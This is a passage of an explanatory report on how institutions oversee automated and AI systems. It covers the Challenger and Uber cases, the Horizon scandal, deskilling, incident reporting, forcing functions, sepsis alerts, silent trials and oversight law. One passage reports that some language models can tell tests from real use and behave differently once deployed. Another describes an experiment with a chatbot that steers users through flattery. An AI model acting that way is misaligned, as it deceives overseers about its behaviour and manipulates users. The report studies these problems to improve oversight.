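Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes if courts assign cases roughly at random to judges who differ in strictness. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. In a method called *contraction*, researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 10 that an algorithm scores as riskiest. They know what the remaining 80 did after release, so they can compare them with the strict judge's 80. If 12 of the algorithm's group failed to return to court and 16 of the strict judge's did, the algorithm's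 selection was better. Lakkaraju and colleagues used contraction to show that algorithms can outperform some judges, according to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023). But researchers still can't tell what the 10 defendants detained by the lenient judge would have done if released. The method would also stop working if every judge followed the same score, because the judges would no longer differ in strictness.

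Another approach is to assume a bad outcome whenever several decision-makers consistently reject the same kind of case. This works if they are right, but if they share a mistake, it becomes part of the data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) mentions doctors who must predict whether a comatose patient will recover before deciding whether to continue life support. If they always withdraw it after a certain injury, those patients die, and nobody can tell whether some would have recovered. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in such gaps depends on unverifiable assumptions. If engineers retrain a model on the completed data, those assumptions carry over into the next version.

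### Failures that have done no harm yet

Even when an institution sees a failure, it may draw the wrong conclusion because nobody got hurt. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber rings should have sealed.

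Engineers had designed the joint so that the gas would not damage the rings, but they found damage after the shuttle's second flight in 1981. They studied it and judged the risk acceptable, partly because the shuttle had returned safely. On later flights they accepted worse damage for similar reasons. Vaughan found that they had mostly followed NASA's procedures, which made it hard for people inside the agency to see that their standards were slipping.

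The space shuttle programme's 24 flights before the Challenger disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they looked. Even if every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, there was a 38% chance that all 24 would succeed.

The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, but their managers gave way after NASA objected. The discussion focused on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The link between cold and damage became clear when the presidential commission that investigated the accident included the flights without damage. Rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above.

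There is much less evidence of normalisation with AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies are giving AI agents more freedom because nothing terrible has happened yet. He gives examples but does not measure how common this is. Ian Reagan and colleagues measured changes in behaviour in a 2021 field study of 20 drivers with partly automated cars. After a month, drivers whose cars could also keep to the centre of a lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention as at the start. But the study was small and looked at individuals, while Vaughan's theory is about organisations.

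The experienced Claude Code users who let it act without approval may have learned which tasks it does reliably, so less checking isn't always a sign of normalisation. To tell the difference, someone would have to measure how often it makes harmful mistakes, instead of relying on the lack of trouble so far.

Uber's self-driving test cars are a better example, though a disputed one. In March 2018 one of the cars killed a pedestrian. Five days earlier Robbie Miller, a manager in the programme, had warned executives by email that accidents routinely damaged the cars, nearly every other day in February, as The Information later reported. The official record looks less alarming, since the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) counted 37 crashes in autonomous mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's.

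### The moral crumple zone

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. She had looked at her phone repeatedly during the trip and looked up about a second before the impact.

According to the NTSB, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. It never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each switch it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Uber had also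 set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the recordings of the operators.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

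Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who co-wrote the study of Sepsis Watch, calls this pattern a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had limited control over, protecting the reputation of the technology and its maker.

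The Uber crash only partly fits this idea. Vasquez could have looked at the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. But Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that people do badly, and then removed the second operator and turned off the car's built-in automatic braking, which might have compensated. Punishing her could not fix these problems. Uber later put a second person back in the cars, left the built-in braking on and removed the one-second delay.

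There is some evidence that the public judges such cases the same way. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes. Participants blamed the human more than the machine when both had erred.

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. In medicine, it is still unclear who should answer for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis. Gitau asks whether it should be the clinician who accepted the advice, the developer of an overconfident model, or the hospital that introduced the model without adequate safeguards, and notes that the EU's AI Act does not settle the matter. Until it is settled, a hospital can discipline a doctor and keep the model, so the next doctor may receive the same bad advice.

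### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain, the law made it easier to blame operators. Horizon was an accounting system that the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Fujitsu supplied it, and it did not use AI. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to make up the difference. Many used their own savings, which balanced the accounts and removed the visible sign of a software fault. Others went to prison for theft or false accounting.

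Many sub-postmasters recall that when they phoned for help, staff told them nobody else was having such problems. Each could see only their own branch. The Post Office and Fujitsu could compare hundreds of unexplained shortfalls, but the Post Office kept treating them as separate cases of dishonesty. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024.

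Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This approach is more than two decades old, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Previously, prosecutors had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament dropped that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, but Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* says the Commission had reached incorrect conclusions.

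In principle, a defendant needs little evidence to rebut the presumption, according to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*. The side relying on the computer must then prove that it was reliable. But a sub-postmaster who suspected a bug had no access to Fujitsu's error logs, where much of the evidence would have been, so even this low threshold was very hard to meet.

In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on changing the law, and it stopped taking submissions that April. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption in March 2026. Under her amendment, courts could still accept computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but would otherwise have to be satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. Lord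 Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said the minister seemed determined to act through court rules instead. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could prove a fault without proper access to the system.

The presumption was still in place after that debate. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which the rule committee made in June, contain no change on computer evidence. A presumption does save time, because computers produce so much of the evidence in ordinary trials that proving each one reliable would be slow. Chakrabarti's exception for unchallenged evidence would have avoided much of this delay. Arbuthnot also said that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function.

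The presumption fits AI badly, because a learned model can be "operating correctly" and still give a wrong answer in 5% of cases. A court would need to know whether the computer was working, what the model's error rate is, and whether that rate applies to cases like the one before it.

The Post Office is also opposing appeals by people convicted over Capture, the accounting software some branches used before Horizon. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, argues that it is unclear how far the convictions relied on Capture and that other evidence seems to exist (Flinders, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*). He may be right about particular cases. The official advisory board on Horizon compensation replied in June 2026 that the Post Office has a blatant conflict of interest and that an independent commission has already found a clear case that the convictions are unsafe.

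### Do people lose the skill to catch errors?

A sub-postmaster could at least count the cash, but other operators depend on trained judgement, and Bainbridge warned in 1983 that such skills fade without practice. The best-known evidence of this with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported it in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025).

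At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on live colonoscopy video. Doctors then used it for some examinations but not others. A study of 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, compared how often they found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after.

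| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. The doctors may have come to rely on the marks and looked less carefully when there were none.

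However, the study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, and it did not randomly assign patients to examination with AI. Critics also pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. AI generally increases detection in randomised trials, but the last row of the table shows that doctors here found fewer adenomas even with AI than before it arrived. Something else probably changed as well, such as the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. If they had instead got into the habit of waiting for the AI's marks, the decline might be easier to reverse.

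Gitau expects a similar decline in skill among pathologists who leave routine bone-marrow samples to AI, but supports this with an argument rather than measurements. Hospitals want this software partly because they have too few specialists, so they would have few people to make up for the lost expertise.

A later experiment tested whether people who use AI acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. Developers who asked the assistant about concepts did better than those who handed over the work, but participants chose how to use it, so the first group may have been keener to learn anyway. The experiment covered only beginners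 and a single task, and it doesn't show that experts forget what they know.

Older evidence suggests that some skills survive. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, but many had trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or working out what had failed. This is discouraging for anyone who checks AI output, since checking depends on that kind of thinking.

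Go is a more hopeful example. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) that professional players made better moves after programs surpassed them. Players can study with a program but must compete without it, so, unlike the Polish doctors, they regularly practice alone and find out how well they do.

### What incident reports capture and miss

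Many institutions rely on staff to report errors. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of near misses to a system run by NASA. NASA cannot fine pilots or take away their licences, and the regulator gives people who report limited protection from penalties. This helps people learn from mistakes before anyone dies. But the reports are voluntary, so their number can rise because flying has become more dangerous or because pilots have become more willing to report.

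Before an error can be reported, somebody also has to notice it and connect it with the AI system. Suppose staff notice 20% of the system's errors, suspect the AI in half of those, and report 30% of the ones they suspect. The institution would receive reports of only 3% of the errors. These numbers are invented, but each step is a real obstacle. Omission errors are especially hard to notice.

For *More than Algorithms* (2023), David Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2015 and 2021 about medical devices that use machine learning. About 93% concerned a problem with the device, most often with the data going into it, and 7% concerned how people used it. Yet problems with use were about four times as likely to have harmed someone. Staff may find it easier to report a broken machine than a colleague who trusted a working one too much,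 so the true share of problems with use could be higher.

Hospitals miss many injuries that have nothing to do with AI. In 2025 the inspector general of the US health department reported that hospitals had failed to capture half of the cases in which Medicare patients were harmed in their care. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend heavily on press coverage, which favours dramatic events such as an armed police response to a bag of crisps. The press probably doesn't report it when a patient accepts a wrongly denied claim.

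An accurate report achieves nothing unless it reaches someone able and willing to act on it. The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school never reached the target database, and Robodebt went ahead despite the lawyers' warning.

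## Which safeguards work?

Researchers have tested changes to what an operator sees on a screen much more rigorously than changes to an organisation, because it is easier to randomly assign people to two versions of a display than to two versions of a welfare agency. The best evidence is therefore about fairly small remedies, often tested in artificial tasks. The evidence for better records, appeals and staffing comes mostly from comparing cases, and there is almost no evidence on whether oversight laws reduce errors.

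### Deciding before seeing the advice

Operators who form their own view before they see the system's output have something to compare it with. A step that makes people think before they accept an answer is called a *cognitive forcing function*. Medicine and aviation already used such steps, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

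*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of presenting AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to decide before they saw its advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. For comparison, others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

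| Share who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing made people rely less on correct suggestions.

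Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong. Forcing gained about 19 points on the AI's errors and lost about 5 on its correct suggestions, so the two effects cancel at an error rate of about 21%. If the effects stayed the same for a system that is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points. It would still be worthwhile if following a wrong output did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. These estimates are rough, because the five-point loss is small and people may treat a more accurate system differently.

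Forcing also takes time, and participants found it more complicated. In an emergency, the delay may outweigh the benefit. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites research suggesting that people under time pressure may balance speed and accuracy better if they see the advice before their first decision. One way to limit these problems is to interrupt only people who seem too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that making people consider the advice closely when their trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. However, this requires tracking how much each person trusts the system, which would be hard in a busy office.

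Later results are mixed. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists forcing steps and second opinions among the measures that helped. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment with 150 people, found no detectable benefit from a forcing step. Participants planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery. They followed 71.7% of the recommendations it steered them toward without a warning, and 53.7% when a second AI system warned them at the time. A group that also had to write a reply to the warning did not differ detectably from the group without warnings. With only 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and resisting manipulation may differ from catching an honest mistake.

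### Explanations and warnings

Many institutions ask for AI that explains its output, but the evidence that explanations work as a safeguard is weak. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that two common kinds of explanation, listing the factors behind an answer and showing similar examples, had no effect. Displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect either. The review also reports that explanations have often increased over-reliance.

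An explanation can still help if it makes an error easier to find. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* tested this with mazes. When a maze was hard to solve but the explanation made a wrong route easy to see, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. According to HealthManagement's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions, although doctors are used to that format.

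Warning people about errors is a relatively simple safeguard. Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in a medical setting for *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In the first, they told participants how often the AI was wrong but varied the wording, and stressing the risk of error worked better than stressing accuracy. An institution could therefore tell staff that a system is wrong in one case out of ten instead of saying it is 90% accurate.

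Operators can't tell from a general warning which output to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested cues that might help. They asked 72 physicians with AI training to assess six fictitious patients, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 available, and put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models, with a coloured traffic light. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

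This is the most encouraging result for a warning, though it comes from a preprint and the researchers tested both cues together. Other models may also detect deliberate errors more easily than natural ones. If all the models learned the same mistake, the light could turn green beside a wrong answer and make it more convincing.

### Planted test cases

An institution can measure whether its reviewers catch errors by giving them errors on purpose. Airports do something similar with *threat image projection*, software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards tells the screener it was a test.

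Planted cases may also counteract the tendency to miss rare targets. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people short practice sessions with frequent targets and feedback on each answer. This helped them stay willing to report targets when targets became rare again. Several other remedies the team tried failed.

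For a benefits agency, the planted case could be an application whose risk score contradicts the evidence in the file. Measuring how often reviewers catch such errors would supply the figure that was missing for the Polish job centres. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for such errors is probably between about 60% and 80%. A reviewer who sees 50 cases a day, one of them planted, would need 100 working days to complete 100 tests, while a team of ten would need 10 days.

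The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, which is difficult if nobody knows what those are. One approach is to alter genuine output slightly. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study that shifted 30% of an AI system's mammogram ratings by one category, without telling the six radiologists who used them. Outside an experiment, the institution would also have to remove each planted case before it affected a patient or claimant.

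### TREWS and sepsis deaths

Few studies of AI in hospitals measure whether patients do better. One of the best-known exceptions is the research on the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model developed at Johns Hopkins University.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports how TREWS performed at five hospitals over two years. The system raised 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient encounters, about one for every 15. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, most of them within three hours. TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases, and 38% of the evaluated alerts were confirmed as sepsis. Both figures are far higher than those the Michigan team found for Epic's original model, though the studies used different patients and different ways of confirming sepsis.

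The developers of TREWS also changed it in response to staff feedback. At one hospital, it raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. This should reduce false alarms, but it gives staff less advance warning.

Roy Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients died in hospital less often if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. After adjustment, the difference was 3.3 percentage points, or 18.7% in relative terms. If faster confirmation caused the whole difference, about one more patient would survive for every 30 whose alerts were confirmed in that time.

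The study can't establish that, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. It compares quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals with TREWS and hospitals without it. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that patients who waited longer may have had a smaller or overwhelmed team, which could have harmed them with or without the alert. The researchers adjusted for the patients' condition but could not account for every difference between the groups.

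Bayesian Health now sells the system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the company's sepsis device on 30 April 2026, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). A 510(k) clearance means the agency considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. The clearance does not resolve the question about deaths.

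Evidence from randomised trials is thinner. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies measured what happened in practice. One was a trial at a single Thai centre that randomly assigned clusters of patients. With the alerts, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. So alerts can speed up treatment, though faster treatment doesn't guarantee that more patients survive. A rapid review by AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, found another 36 before-and-after studies of sepsis programmes with no separate comparison group. Any improvement in those studies could have come from other changes at the hospital.

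### Silent trials and the power to stop

In a *silent trial*, a model runs on live cases but operators don't see its output. Mistakes therefore can't harm anyone, and the model's predictions can't influence the outcomes used to judge it. Jethro Kwong and colleagues describe an example in *The Silent Trial* (2022). Their model predicted whether infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial. The team traced the failure to differences in the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

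A silent trial delays any benefit from the model, and it may need many cases. If 7% of admissions involve sepsis, a hospital needs more than 1,400 admissions to see 100 cases. Even then, a measured sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A school could use a silent trial to count a gun detector's false alarms, but it would see too few guns to measure how many the detector misses. The trial also can't show how operators will react, because they don't see the output.

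With staged release, a hospital can introduce a system one ward at a time in random order and compare wards that have it with those still waiting. This would have answered the main question that the TREWS study left open, though it would have slowed the launch.

Language models may also need testing in real work because some can tell a test from actual use. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that this has become more common. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently once deployed. Running it silently on real cases should make it harder for the model to tell that it is being tested.

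Institutions also have to keep checking AI systems after launch, because conditions change. When COVID-19 reached the United States, daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose by 43% across 24 hospitals while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Samuel Finlayson and colleagues explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The committee responsible for clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020.

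The number of alerts is a useful early signal because staff can count them without waiting for diagnoses. But the number can stay constant while accuracy falls, so someone also has to check a sample of outcomes. Gaube and colleagues recommend separating this long-term oversight from the review of individual outputs, since a radiologist correcting one report can't see a trend across thousands.

The Michigan case shows why somebody needs the authority to stop a system, but nobody has compared error rates at hospitals with and without a committee that has this authority. Staff also need another way to work once the system is off, especially if they depend on it.

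### Training, time and records

Some experimental evidence supports training operators on a system's failures. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people operate a simulated industrial plant with an automated adviser. Participants who had experienced its rare failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. General AI training may do less, since it did not fully protect the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* from automation bias.

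Reviewers also need time, but time alone may not be enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which people with subject expertise had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on the system's known weaknesses and on borderline cases, but the workshops did not measure whether this caught more errors. Given the mixed evidence on time pressure, an institution should test whether longer reviews catch more mistakes before it pays for them.

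An audit of overrides should include outputs that staff accepted as well as those they rejected. Otherwise it will examine only the staff who disagreed with the system and miss those who approved its mistakes. These audits are expensive because an expert has to decide each sampled case again without seeing the system's output. The argument for them is strong, but it rests on reasoning and on cases like Poland's, not on trials.

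The case for connecting records also comes from individual failures. If the analyst's note about the Minab school had reached the target database, planners might have seen it. But connecting records can also spread errors, as happened with the Dutch tax authority's blacklists. Each connected record therefore needs a date, a source and somebody responsible for correcting it everywhere it appears.

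Appeals correct mistakes only for people who appeal, and many never do. When an appeal succeeds, the agency could search for other decisions made in the same way. It could also stop collecting a disputed debt until the appeal has been heard. Both measures might have limited the harm from Robodebt. They would also slow collection and give the agency more work.

High-reliability organisations offer further models, such as frequent practice and close attention to small failures. The Navy's Aegis reforms are an example, but nobody has measured how much they reduced accidents. There is better evidence on checklists, which hospitals borrowed from aviation. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Alex Haynes and colleagues found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced one. In *Introduction of Surgical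 Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall across 101 hospitals. Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use the checklist. The results may differ because teams in the first study received more help to use it properly. If so, institutions that copy a procedure without that help may not get the same benefit.

### What the law requires

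Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including many used in medicine, policing and welfare, to design them so that human overseers can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

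Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be enabled to stay aware of automation bias, but people can know about a bias and still show it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It requires two people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but national law can exempt the police.

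These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives institutions more time to prepare, but evidence about whether Article 14 works will also come later. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

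The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though a person need not approve every attack. It also requires realistic testing, training, and displays that trained operators can readily understand, all of which could have helped the 2003 Patriot crews. But it sets no standard for how often operators must recognise a wrong target, and because it applies to weapons, it is a poor fit for planning software such as Maven.

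Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, and lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them contest it, put their case and obtain human intervention. Organisations have a reason to describe a nominal review as meaningful, because they can then avoid these safeguards. Regulators could test the description by asking how often reviewers catch planted errors, but the Act does not require organisations to measure this.

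### When to remove the reviewer or the system

Sometimes the best change is to remove a human check. Let *e* be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *h* the share of right outputs that she changes to wrong ones. Her review improves accuracy only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *h*.

For a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors, the limits are as follows.

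| Share of outputs that are wrong | Review improves accuracy only if she spoils fewer than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% of right outputs |
| 5% | 2.1% of right outputs |
| 1% | 0.4% of right outputs |

A reviewer can therefore be careful and still make an accurate system worse. In the MASAI trial, dropping the second radiologist for most mammograms cut the reading work by almost half. An institution could use the time it saves for appeals or for cases the model handles poorly. But a reviewer may still be worth keeping if she catches rare errors that do far more harm than the ones she adds, or if she gives claimants a chance to be heard. Before removing her, the institution should measure *c* and *h*, and afterwards it should keep auditing a sample to detect whether the model gets worse.

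The case against deploying a system is strongest when a wrong output could do serious harm and nobody can check it in time. It is also strong when the promised savings depend on leaving out the checks, as they did with Robodebt. If an agency counts the cost of investigations and appeals from the start, it may find that the system saves nothing. Amsterdam ended Smart Check after a pilot, which shows that an agency can reject a system before putting it into full use.

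Rejecting a system can also do harm if the existing procedure is worse, and human examiners can be very inconsistent. An agency that measures only the new system's errors can't tell whether claimants would be better off without it.
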